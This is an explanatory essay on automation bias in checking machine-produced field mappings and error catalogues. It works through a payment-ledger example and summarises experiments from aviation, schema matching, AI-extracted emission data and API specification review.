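# Automation bias in checking field mappings, error catalogues and other unfamiliar factual work

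## The task of checking and the terms used

Automation bias is the tendency to favour the output of an automated system over contrary evidence that a person has or could easily get. Researchers first described it among pilots and have since studied it in medicine, law and public administration. It is also relevant to a common kind of office work, in which an analyst checks a table that a machine has extracted from documents.

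Field mappings and error catalogues are tables that often come up when organisations connect their computer systems. A field mapping shows which field in one data system corresponds to which field in another, with any conversion the data need. An error catalogue lists the error codes that a system can return, with the meaning and cause of each. The tool is any automated system that produces such a table, from a string-matching program that pairs fields with similar names to a language model. The checker is the person who reviews the tool's output against its source material, which may be documents, schemas (formal descriptions of how a system stores its data), code or other tables. Checking with the tool's answer in view is called dependent verification. In independent verification, the checker redoes the work without seeing the tool's answer and then compares the two results.

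Checking a mapping is an objective task, since a fixed rule or source, not taste, determines whether the answer is right. It is often also unfamiliar, because the checker has not learned the system's rules.

### A small example

Suppose a shop takes card payments through a payment service and keeps its accounts in a ledger. When a customer pays 100.00, the service keeps a fee of 3.00 and pays out 97.00. The shop wants its payments to flow into the ledger automatically, and a tool has produced this mapping from the documentation of the two systems:

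| Payment service field | Ledger field | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| `txn_id` | `reference` | none |
| `net_amt` | `gross_amount` | cents to whole units |
| `fee_amt` | `processing_fee` | cents to whole units |
| `paid_at` | `posting_date` | drop the time of day |

The second row is wrong. The payment service's documentation defines `net_amt` as the sum the service pays out after its fee. The ledger's documentation defines `gross_amount` as the sum the customer paid. The correct match for `gross_amount` is `charge_amt`. With this error, the ledger records a payment of 100.00 as 97.00, and if it then subtracts the fee, it gets 94.00. No program crashes, since both fields hold sums of money in the same format.

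The tool has also produced an error catalogue:

| Code | Meaning | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| E101 | Card declined | The customer's bank refused the charge |
| E117 | Card expired | The expiry date has passed |
| E140 | Duplicate request | The shop sent the same payment twice |

All three rows are right, but the tool left out a fourth code in the documentation, E126, which means that the service has accepted the charge but is holding the payout for review. A programmer who works from the catalogue will not handle E126, so the shop may record money as received before it arrives.

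A commission error is accepting something wrong that the tool suggested, as when a checker passes the `net_amt` row. An omission error is missing something because the tool did not flag it, as when a checker signs off the catalogue without E126.

The missing row is harder to notice than the wrong one because people check from the table to the documentation. A checker can find a wrong row by looking up `net_amt` in the documentation and comparing the descriptions. But someone could verify every line of the catalogue and still miss E126, because finding it requires checking each code in the documentation against the table. The codes also do not run in sequence, so the missing row leaves no visible gap.

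A second reason is psychological. People notice what is present more readily than what is absent, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. In *Making Absence Visible*, Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026) showed 100 people bar charts that compared one entity, such as a country's energy production, with others. Some categories were empty or nearly empty for that entity. When the researchers simply asked how the entity compared, 31% of answers mentioned something missing if the comparison was a world aggregate, and 50% did if it was a few concrete examples. When they then asked what seemed to be missing, the figures rose to 88% and 91%. Some of that increase must come from the question itself, which invited answers about absence and always came second. The first figures are more relevant to a checker, since nobody prompts an analyst about E126. The participants also had the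 advantage of seeing the comparison on the same screen. The researchers point out that noticing an absence depends on expecting a presence. They suggest, but did not test, that people who know little of a subject will find it harder to form such expectations.

The evidence is less clear on whether people who use automated aids make more omission errors than commission errors. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that alerts prescribers to medication errors, participants made more omission errors overall, but the difference was statistically significant at only one of three levels of task difficulty. Students in a flight simulation made more commission errors, but their instruments displayed the unannounced events, whereas the evidence for E126 is in a different document from the table.

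### Automation bias and its neighbours

The vocabulary comes from aviation research of the 1990s. The aviation industry and its safety agencies had pushed automation into the cockpit to reduce human error, and a group of researchers including Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka asked whether the new aids created errors of their own. According to Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Mosier and her co-workers introduced the phrase "automation bias" in a study of pilots in a simulated flight. The pilots made both omission and commission errors, and so did students in later laboratory work. The group's formal definition, quoted in full in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a later paper on hiring software, describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A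 heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as reading the alert instead of the instruments.

This can happen even with unsophisticated tools. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches. Those who relied on the system preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were stealing, despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong.

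Complacency is a failure to monitor. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire to measure it, finds that definitions broadly agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than a reasonable standard requires, and performs worse as a result. A checker who ticks 200 rows without opening the documentation is complacent. If the checker opens it, reads "after fees" and still passes the `net_amt` row, assuming the tool must be right, that is automation bias but not complacency. The two overlap when a checker could easily have looked but did not.

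Researchers have not agreed on how to separate automation bias from complacency. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish them by the type of failure, with wrong advice leading to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies by Romeo and Conti (2025), uses the two terms interchangeably for simplicity. For checking tables, it seems more useful to ask whether the checker looked at the source, because a rule requiring checkers to open the documentation would help the first of the two checkers above but not the second.

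Overreliance, the widest of these terms, means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, whatever the cause. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) treated it as misuse of automation and counted monitoring failures and biased decisions among its results. The word can mislead because it seems to name a motive. Alberdi and colleagues object to it for that reason, and also to "complacency", which blames the operator. In their case study of breast screening, software marked suspicious areas on X-ray images, and some readers made worse decisions on some cases with the software than without it, even though readers reported mistrusting it. One mechanism they propose does not involve trust: dismissing false prompts uses up time and attention, so the reader searches the rest of the image less thoroughly. Overreliance is therefore best understood as an outcome whose cause is left open.

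Reasonable trust can produce the same outcome. Suppose the tool gets 95% of rows right and a checker working alone from the documentation would get 90%. Over 200 rows, accepting everything leaves 10 wrong rows and starting afresh leaves 20. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) generalises this point with a signal detection model, in which greater readiness to accept the AI's advice improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the person but can do harm when the person is more accurate. A checker who trusts a good tool will sometimes pass an error, so a passed error alone does not prove that the checker reasoned badly.

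### The test for bias

An accepted error shows automation bias only if the same person would have done better reading the source without the tool's output. A checker who has never learned the difference between gross and net might well pair `net_amt` with `gross_amount` even when working from the two sets of documentation alone. In that case, passing the tool's row is overreliance but not automation bias, and the remedy is to teach the checker the difference. With the error catalogue, however, anyone who copied the codes out of the documentation would come across E126, so a checker who passes the table that omits it has very probably done worse because of the tool's output.

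No one can both see and not see the same output, so experimenters have to approximate the comparison, for example by comparing performance on similar tasks with and without the aid. Skitka used this design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Out of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. In the prescribing experiment, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to give an alert than in a control condition without the software.

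A second approach uses each person's own first judgement as the baseline. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue image was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their judgement. Across 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to match the AI 67 times. In 29 of these they corrected a mistake, and in 38 they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one. The paper reports the latter as an automation bias rate of about 7%. The measure is strict because it counts only people who had first given the right answer. But the 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher than 7%. The measure also leaves out anyone who would have worked out the answer but never tried after seeing the tool's, which is the usual situation for a person checking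 a finished table.

A tool can cause bias in this sense, by leading people into its mistakes, and still be useful. In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts cut errors by 58.8% compared with the control condition, and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. Whether such a tool helps on balance depends on how often it is wrong.

### Undercorrection and overcorrection

Checkers can fail in two directions. Undercorrection is the share of wrong outputs that the checker passes as right, and overcorrection is the share of right outputs that the checker marks as wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, write them as simple fractions. With I wrong items, of which the checker passes I_U, and C right items, of which the checker rejects C_O:

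undercorrection = I_U / I

overcorrection = C_O / C

The miss rate is a share of the wrong rows, while the rate of spoiled entries is a share of the right ones, a much larger group in a mostly correct table. Suppose a mapping has 200 rows, 10 of them wrong. A checker who misses 30% of the wrong rows and replaces 10% of the correct entries with incorrect ones leaves 3 errors and adds 19. The table then has 22 wrong rows, compared with 10 before checking.

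Checking reduces the number of errors only if the checker repairs more rows than they spoil. This checker repairs seven, so the break-even point is spoiling 7 of the 190 correct rows, an overcorrection rate of about 3.7%. The same repair and overcorrection rates would give a much better result with a worse tool. If 60 of the 200 rows were wrong, the checker would leave 18 of them unrepaired and spoil 14 correct ones, for a total of 32 wrong rows, roughly half the original number.

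The calculation assumes that every wrong row the checker flags is corrected properly. But a checker who replaces a wrong `net_amt` with `fee_amt`, which is also wrong, has detected the error without removing it. The definitions above count only detection, so real tables may contain more errors than the calculation suggests. The calculation also assumes that every right row the checker rejects ends up wrong. If a colleague reviews the rejected rows, many of the 19 may be kept, though the review takes the colleague's time. Neither rate reflects the missing E126, because both count only rows that the tool produced.

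The two failures are not always equally serious. An unnoticed error in a ledger may matter far more than a needless query. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI regulation, observes that human oversight may better serve its purpose of reducing risk when people correct too much than when they correct too little. It adds that systematic overcorrection also harms the organisation that bears the consequences of the errors and the people whose rights a wrongly altered decision may affect.

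### Judging better and rejecting more

A checker who starts catching more wrong rows may have become better at telling wrong rows from right ones, or may just be rejecting more rows overall. Signal detection theory, a statistical framework for decisions under uncertainty, separates these two possibilities. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI recommendations, and *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies it to validating information that an AI has extracted, a task very close to checking mappings.

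The theory treats each row as giving the checker some impression of how sound it is. Impressions of right and wrong rows overlap, and the checker accepts any row whose impression clears a certain bar. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two sets of impressions lie. The criterion, written c, measures where the checker has set the bar. If R is the share of right rows that the checker accepts and W the share of wrong rows, then

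d′ = z(R) − z(W)

c = −½ [z(R) + z(W)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A negative c means a leaning towards acceptance. The checker in the example accepts 90% of right rows and 30% of wrong ones, which gives d′ = 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.80 and c = −0.38.

Now let the same person, with the same understanding of the two systems, become suspicious and accept only 70% of right rows and 10% of wrong ones. The value of d′ is still 1.80, and c has moved to +0.38. Undercorrection has fallen from 30% to 10%, which looks like an improvement until one counts the rows:

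| Checker | Wrong rows missed | Right rows spoiled | Wrong rows left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| Checker in the example | 30% | 10% | 22 |
| Same sensitivity, quicker to reject | 10% | 30% | 58 |
| Same sensitivity, best possible bar | 77% | 0.6% | about 9 |
| Higher sensitivity | 30% | 1% | about 5 |

If the two sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, as the standard model assumes, the checker in the fourth row can't do much better than leaving a 95% correct table alone, wherever the bar is set, and with the bar in the best place the checker passes three-quarters of the errors. An observer who looked only at undercorrection would call that severe overreliance. To get substantially below ten wrong rows, the checker has to get better at telling right rows from wrong ones, for instance by learning what "net" means in the payment service's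 documentation.

A change in working procedure can move people's bar for rejecting a value and leave their sensitivity much the same. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check values that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, and required some of them to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one. That group passed more wrong values and rejected fewer right ones, as one would expect if the extra typing had made people less willing to reject. In the researchers' statistical models, overall accuracy did not change.

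## What happens when people check suggested mappings and extracted values

Two experiments closely resemble the work of checking a mapping. In one, students matched the fields of two databases, and some of the students had suggestions from an algorithm. In the other, the study by Beck and colleagues described above, people checked emission figures against tables in company reports. Both tasks had fixed right answers, and neither group had much expertise in the subject. Only the database experiment included people who worked without suggestions, so it is the only one that can test whether suggestions made people do worse.

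### Matching the fields of two databases

Database researchers call this task schema matching, and they have long assumed that an algorithm should propose the pairs and a human expert should validate them. Gal and Shraga (2020), in *Human's Role in-the-Loop*, question that assumption, drawing on an experiment they published with Rakefet Ackerman and Tomer Sagi in 2019. In their summary, people who see an algorithm's suggestion tend to accept it as true.

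The 106 participants were industrial engineering undergraduates who had taken courses in logistics and database management. After a briefing and a small practice example, they matched two real purchase-order schemas, one with 142 fields and the other with 46. Each student considered about 51 of the 6,532 possible pairs and entered their confidence in each match as a percentage. The researchers compared the matches with a reference mapping that experts had compiled over the years. Technical faults spoiled six students' results.

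The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four levels of help:

| Level of help | What the student had |
|---|---|
| None | The two schemas only |
| Limited | A button that gave a suggestion, for up to eight uses |
| Unlimited | The same button with no limit |
| Validation | The algorithm's mapping already filled in, to accept, change or complete |

The last level is closest to an analyst's job. The algorithm was simple. It paired fields whose names were spelled or sounded alike, and its F1 score on these schemas was about 0.5.

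F1 combines two measures of a mapping. Precision, P, is the share of proposed pairs that are right. Recall, R, is the share of all the right pairs that the mapping contains. A wrong row lowers precision and a missing row lowers recall. F1 is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which stays low if either of them is low. Shraga and Gal (2021), in *PoWareMatch*, tested the same name-matching algorithm on the same two schemas and found a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.74 at its best setting, which gives an F1 of about 0.58. In other words, it found three-quarters of the right pairs, but more than half of what it proposed was wrong. Anyone validating its output had plenty of errors to find.

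The students were overconfident. On average, their confidence exceeded their precision by 0.26, a difference the researchers call calibration. With that gap, a student who got half of the pairs right would have been about 76% confident in them. The gap was above 0.3 for 45 students, and only eight were underconfident.

They were also poor at telling which of their matches were right. Resolution measures this by pairing each of a person's right matches with each of their wrong ones and comparing the confidence they gave to the two. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the right match always received the higher confidence and 0 means confidence was unrelated to correctness. The average was 0.16, so the right match received the higher confidence in only about 58 of every 100 pairs. Just 25 students showed a statistically reliable link between confidence and correctness, and two of those tended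 to be more confident in their wrong matches.

In Shraga and Gal's later data, from 175 people who matched the same schemas, people got 55% of their matches right on average. Among matches in which they declared complete confidence, the figure was 66%. An analyst who rechecks only the rows they feel unsure about would therefore miss many errors.

### Did the suggestions make people worse?

The researchers combined the students who received the filled-in mapping with those who pressed the button for help, and compared them with the students who had no help or had the button but never pressed it. The students who had not used suggestions performed better, though both groups were overconfident. The researchers think that people process the problem less deeply when they have a suggestion, and they conclude that people are more useful taking part in matching than validating it.

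This is the nearest thing to direct evidence of automation bias in field mapping, but it has weaknesses. The main one is that some students chose to ask for help, so the two groups were not purely random. If the students who struggled most asked most often, the group with suggestions would contain weaker students and would do worse even if the suggestions did no harm. Comparing only the students who had no help with those who received the filled-in mapping would avoid this problem, because they were assigned at random, but the published comparison merges the groups.

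The algorithm's quality also matters. The researchers measured performance here by whether the matches people made were right, which ignores the matches they missed. Shraga and Gal's 175 people had an average precision of 0.55 and a recall of only 0.29, for an F1 of 0.38. A student who copied the algorithm's mapping without checking it would have had slightly lower precision but far higher recall, and so a much higher F1. Some of what looks like excessive deference may have been a sensible way for a beginner to cover 6,532 possible pairs.

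The effect does not seem to have been very large either. Correctness varied less with whether people used suggestions than with how long they took over a decision or how many other people had made the same match. When Shraga and Gal later built a program to predict which human matches were right, they left out the use of suggestions because it was less predictive. Among the best tenth of the students, those who used suggestions were right 86% of the time.

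The researchers also do not report how many of the algorithm's wrong pairs the students in the validation group passed (the undercorrection rate), or how many of its right pairs the students removed. The undercorrection rate would matter most to someone who commissions checks.

### Errors that people and tools share

People are most useful for checking a tool when they make different mistakes from it, but in schema matching they often make the same ones. Shraga, Gal and Roitman (2018) found in *What type of a matcher are you* that people's matches usually resemble those of intuitive algorithms, such as ones that compare field names. A checker could also make the mistake in the `net_amt` row unaided, so rows like it are a poor test for automation bias.

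Early language models had the same weakness. *Schema Matching with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the model sometimes gave too much weight to similar names and ignored what the documentation said the fields were for. For instance, it readily matched two fields because both held the time of an event, even when the events were clearly different.

What people look at while matching may matter as much as what they know. Shraga, Amir and Gal (2020), in *Learning to Characterize Matching Experts*, recorded mouse movements along with decisions. They describe one accurate matcher whose cursor moved between the descriptions of both schemas and the grid of matches. Another, who made mistakes early and kept making them, was overconfident and consistently stayed away from the details of one schema. A third was precise but found less than a fifth of the correct pairs, and apparently never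 reached the fields nested deeper in one schema. Someone who read only the third matcher's output would see almost entirely correct rows and could miss how many pairs were absent. These examples were chosen from a larger group, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

Among the 175 students, the top tenth reached an F1 of 0.81 and the bottom tenth 0.08. The students' entrance exam scores were well above the national average, but only 14% rated their knowledge of the subject above the lowest point on a five-point scale. On average, they did worse than three simple algorithms, which scored between 0.58 and 0.62.

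### Newer tools

The tools have changed a great deal since 2019. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 used a dataset's column names, example values and sample rows to match each column to its counterpart, or mark it as having none, in a single step. Data engineers did the same job by hand, looking at column names and sample values. The datasets had only five to ten fields each. Neither the model nor the engineers worked from the kind of documentation that separates `net_amt` from `charge_amt`, so a checker who opens it would have evidence they did not use.

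Two studies from 2025 found that people matched fields more accurately with tools that use a language model. In *LLMATCH* (2025), four people had two minutes per task to align two schemas, with and without a language model's suggestions. Their average F1 was notably higher with the suggestions. *BDIViz* (Silva and Freire, 2025) describes a visual tool for matching biomedical data, in which a language model helps to validate the matches. Domain experts who tried both the tool and more basic approaches matched fields faster and more accurately with the tool.

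These results conflict with the 2019 experiment less than they might seem to. Four people is a very small sample, and a two-minute limit favours anyone who has a ready-made answer. The biomedical tool combines suggestions with better ways of exploring the data, so the gain may have come from either. More importantly, people can adopt some of a tool's mistakes and still do better overall with it, as happened with the prescribing software. Neither study establishes how many wrong suggestions people accept.

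### Checking figures that an AI extracted

Beck and colleagues did measure this, in a task where the checker sees the output and the source side by side. They drew their hypotheses from research on survey coding, in which clerks sort people's written answers into categories and a second clerk reviews the first one's choices. That is dependent verification, and earlier work had identified four principles that lead reviewers astray:

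1. People try to save mental effort, and may accept a suggestion without evaluating it thoroughly.
2. They rely on rules of thumb instead of assessing each case. Beck and colleagues took the relevant one to be the first impression.
3. Feelings such as liking, familiarity or trust in a source can override reasoning.
4. They expect a system to behave logically and not randomly, so they assume that a suggestion has a good reason behind it.

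The researchers tested the first three principles. They left the fourth untested because their design could not reveal what people assumed about the system.

Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value for the company's emissions in one year and category, "according to the AI", and participants were asked whether it was correct. The categories, called scopes, are a company's direct emissions, emissions from the electricity it buys, and other indirect emissions. The rules for a valid figure were at the bottom of every screen. For example, a figure had to cover the whole company and be in tonnes, not a percentage.

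The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand instead of using AI, which gave them full control over which values were wrong. They modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made on such tables. Experts had already established the right answers. The researchers recruited participants living in the United States through an online platform that pays people for short tasks.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight groups that differed in three ways. Only some participants had to type in corrections. The first three values were all correct for some people and all wrong for others. Half of the participants could earn a bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth. The researchers scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value and three a correct one.

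### Which errors people caught

Overall, people judged about two-thirds of the values correctly. Their success depended heavily on what was wrong with the value:

| Error in the suggested value | Share of people who caught it | Similar error in the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% | Code E117 copied as E171 |
| Right number from the wrong cell (another year or scope) | about 77% | The meaning of E117 placed beside E101 |
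| Number that breaks the definition rules | 31% | `net_amt` matched with `gross_amount` |

A checker can find a misspelt number by comparing characters, without understanding either document. Finding a number from the wrong cell requires reading the row and column headings. To find a figure that breaks the rules, the checker has to know what counts as valid and notice that this figure doesn't qualify, even though it appears in the table and looks like the others. The wrong row in the payment mapping is an error of this last kind, because `net_amt` looks normal to anyone who doesn't know what "net" means in the payment service.

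The seven scored tables contained only four wrong values, one for each kind of error (the researchers counted wrong year and wrong scope separately), so each percentage may largely reflect how hard one particular table was. The gap between 77% and 31% is wide enough that the ranking is probably sound, but the exact percentages would change with other tables.

Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they could not include a group that read the tables without a suggested value, so we cannot know from their study whether people would have done better without one. By the test set out earlier, their results show overreliance but cannot show automation bias. Perhaps many of the 69% who accepted the value that broke the rules would have picked the same wrong number by themselves.

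In the table for the company BlackBerry, the suggested value was right, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two accepted ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of people accepted the value, although anyone who simply deferred to the AI would have done so. It seems more likely that people did not understand the rule and went by what looked plausible, which led them to accept a bad value in one table and reject a good one in another.

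People also spent about as long on tables with a wrong value (54 seconds on average) as on tables with a correct one (55 seconds).

### Effort, first impressions, pay and attitude

As the previous section described, people who had to type in a replacement accepted more wrong values and wrongly changed fewer right ones. In a simple comparison of the groups, they were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%), a statistically significant difference. But accuracy was the same in both groups in the regression models, which adjust for age, sex, ethnicity, attitude to AI and time spent.

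The simple comparison deserves some weight because the typing requirement was assigned at random. The models adjust for time spent on the task, which typing may have changed, so they can hide part of an effect. But two percentage points is a small difference in either case. Beck and colleagues published the study in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. In that version's abstract, they report the fewer corrections and the larger number of accepted errors, but do not claim that the typing requirement changed accuracy.

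How this applies to an analyst's table depends on how much of the table is wrong. More than half of the scored values in this experiment were wrong. If extra typing did not reduce accuracy even there, it might improve accuracy in a mapping that is 95% right, where the main danger is that the checker changes correct rows to wrong ones. However, the checker would also let more errors through.

People whose first three values were wrong accepted and rejected later values at much the same rates as people whose first three were right. This held when participants who had given the same answer on all ten screens were excluded. The researchers suggest that people either held beliefs about AI too firm for three examples to change, or judged each table independently. But each person checked only ten tables, and an analyst who has ticked 150 correct rows may judge the next one differently.

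The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy either. It was only £0.75 and went to the top tenth, so many people may have thought they could not win it. Beck and colleagues also consider that people may already have been trying their best and that the difficulty of the task limited their accuracy. The 31% and 21% results fit that explanation, since a bonus would not help people who did not know the rules.

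Attitude to AI mattered most. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a seemingly unrelated survey about AI and automation. The more favourable their views, the more wrong values they later accepted. Sceptics also rejected more correct values, but were more accurate overall. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with more favourable views.

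Most of the scored values were wrong, which favoured people who were quick to reject, so this result is not a good reason for a firm to give its mappings to sceptics. The two checkers from the previous section had the same sensitivity, but they would score differently on four wrong values and three right ones. The one who accepts 90% of right rows and 30% of wrong ones would score 79%, and the more suspicious one, who accepts 70% and 10%, would score 81%. On the mostly correct mapping, though, the suspicious checker left far more wrong rows than the other. The sceptics' advantage may therefore come from how readily they rejected values, and might reverse with a good tool. The researchers also did not assign people's attitudes, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how much they knew about AI's mistakes.

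### Interface specifications and error catalogues

Experiments in which people check an AI-made error catalogue, or an AI's summary of a system's logs, are hard to find and may not exist. The closest study concerns API specifications. An API (application programming interface) is the set of operations that one program offers to others, and its specification lists those operations and the data fields they use. A tool would draw both a mapping and an error catalogue from this kind of document.

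Ahmad, Macvean and colleagues (2026), in *The Perfection Paradox*, asked 16 experienced API designers to review three specifications for a children's social media platform. Professional engineers had written two of them, and a language model trained on Google's design rules had written the other. The reviewers did not know which one the model had written. They rated each specification on 11 qualities and justified every score in writing.

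The AI's specification received the highest average score on ten of the 11 qualities and tied for the highest on the other. Reviewers also rated it best for meeting the requirements, at 3.19 out of 5, against 2.00 and 2.31 for the engineers' versions. But although the requirements called for parental monitoring, the specification gave parents no way to block categories of content or restrict which accounts their children could follow. The requirements document had not listed these features, so a reviewer could find the gap only by working out what parental monitoring would involve. That is harder than finding the missing code E126, which appears in the documentation.

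Ahmad and colleagues call this an "illusion of correctness". They think the specification followed the formal rules so perfectly that experts found it hard to criticise its logic. Reviewers usually treat inconsistent names and clumsy structure as early signs of deeper problems, so when an AI removes these signs, the remaining errors are harder to suspect. A tidy mapping could mislead a checker in the same way, because a wrong row is formatted as neatly as the right ones.

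The evidence that polish hid the flaws is suggestive at best. Some of the experts did see problems. One objected that the specification handled likes and comments in the same simple way, although comments in a large system often need stricter guarantees that every user sees the same thing. The researchers did not count how many reviewers noticed each flaw. They also had no version with the same flaws and a rougher finish, which they would need to isolate the effect of polish. Three of the four researchers work at Google, whose design rules served as the standard of quality.

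When the researchers asked which of three specifications the AI had written, only three of the 16 experts chose correctly. Guessing would produce about five correct answers, so three is not far from chance, although the paper describes it as significantly worse. Most reviewers therefore believed a person had written the AI's specification, so if its polish made them less careful, trust in machines cannot have been the reason.

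## The view that checkers trust the tool over their own reading

The oldest explanation of automation bias is trust. On this view, the checker who reads "after fees" still passes the `net_amt` row because they think the tool is more likely to be right than their own reading of an unfamiliar page.

This explanation is quite plausible. Deferring to a good tool usually works, and some people see computers as authorities. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a magazine article on Skitka's research, gives deference to authority as one of several explanations, noting that people tend to go along with authority figures, especially when they think the authority is smarter than they are.

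Professional training does not seem to prevent people from trusting a tool over their own reading. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to a fictitious treatment. In the first experiment the treatment worked equally well for both groups, and in the second it did not work at all. The participating physicians had enough information to override the AI's classification, but they relied on it. In the second experiment they did not notice that the treatment was useless. Still, physicians might have followed the same classification from a colleague, so the result does not show that the AI's authority was the cause.

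### The flight simulations

Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues ran the founding experiments. In the one Skitka reported to NASA, 80 students each completed eight short flights on a screen divided into four parts. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge moved into its red zone. For half the students, the fourth part of the screen held an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

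The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six, for example by reporting a gauge in the red zone when it was not.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 right | 71.9 right |
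| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 missed (41%) | 0.2 missed (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.9 followed (65%) | no instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 right | 83.7 right |

The correct gauges were on the same screen throughout, yet students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none. In a second experiment with 144 students, some of whom worked in pairs, participants followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. Having a second person watch the screen made no significant difference.

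The aid still helped overall. With it, the students made about 11 more correct responses on the events it announced and about six fewer on the others. Their average score of 88.7 was almost exactly what they would have got by always following the aid. Relying on it was therefore reasonable for someone who could not do better, but these students could have done better by looking at the gauges.

Professional pilots made the same kind of error. According to Aviation Today, pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco saw a false message that an engine was on fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer.

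Mosier, Skitka and Heers add that pilots who described how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. The message may have changed what the pilots thought they were seeing, or they may have filled in a justification later. Neither possibility quite fits the trust explanation, in which a person reads the contrary evidence correctly and sets it aside.

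The magazine article also suggests that people may defer to a computer they trust only modestly if they trust their own judgment less. A pilot who has not followed events closely may doubt his own grasp of the situation more than he doubts the computer. An analyst who is new to both systems in a mapping may likewise trust the tool more than their own reading.

### Did they look at the gauges?

The students estimated that the aid gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. If they followed it out of trust, it was not because they overestimated how often it was right.

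Differences between the students fit the trust explanation better. Those who believed that the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (correlation 0.59), and those who thought it often gave wrong instructions followed fewer (−0.44). Skitka's text describes the second figure the other way round, as if the students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the measure was the share of events that students thought the aid got wrong. The students answered both questions after the flights. A student who never compared the aid with the gauges would have obeyed more wrong instructions and noticed fewer of them, and so would have rated the aid more highly. The correlations could therefore arise even if trust had no influence on behaviour.

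Skitka tested the explanation more directly with written scenarios that gave people both readings. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying an aircraft and had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which differed in how often each source was said to be right and how far away the nearest airport was. Two more groups answered similar questions about a car and a nuclear reactor.

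Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The averages were 0.01 for the aircraft, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor, so people showed no general preference for the computer. In the aircraft scenario, most people followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably acted before reading the gauges, rather than reading them and discounting them.

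This is the strongest evidence against the trust explanation, but it doesn't settle the matter for checkers. The students received a reliability figure for each source and only had to compare two numbers. An analyst has no such figure for their own understanding of a page of documentation, and that is where self-doubt can have the most influence. The averages also hide a split in the aircraft scenario, where one cluster of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

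The scenarios also raised a problem with the simulator results. In the car and reactor scenarios, people tended to favour whichever source called for action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the simulator, the aid's wrong instructions were to act, while the gauges usually implied that students should do nothing, so some of the 65% may reflect a preference for acting. Someone checking a mapping accepts a row by leaving it alone, so the same preference would lead them to change rows. The simulator's rate of commission errors may therefore not carry over.

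### What a label adds

If people defer to a machine's authority, they should accept a wrong answer more often when they believe a machine produced it. Researchers can test this by keeping the answer the same and changing only its stated source.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly given by either a colleague or an algorithm. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The fair mark was 8 for four correct answers and 2 for one. The teachers then gave their own mark.

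When the mark of 5 was too low, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought it came from a colleague and about 1.6 points if they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too high, its supposed source made no detectable difference.

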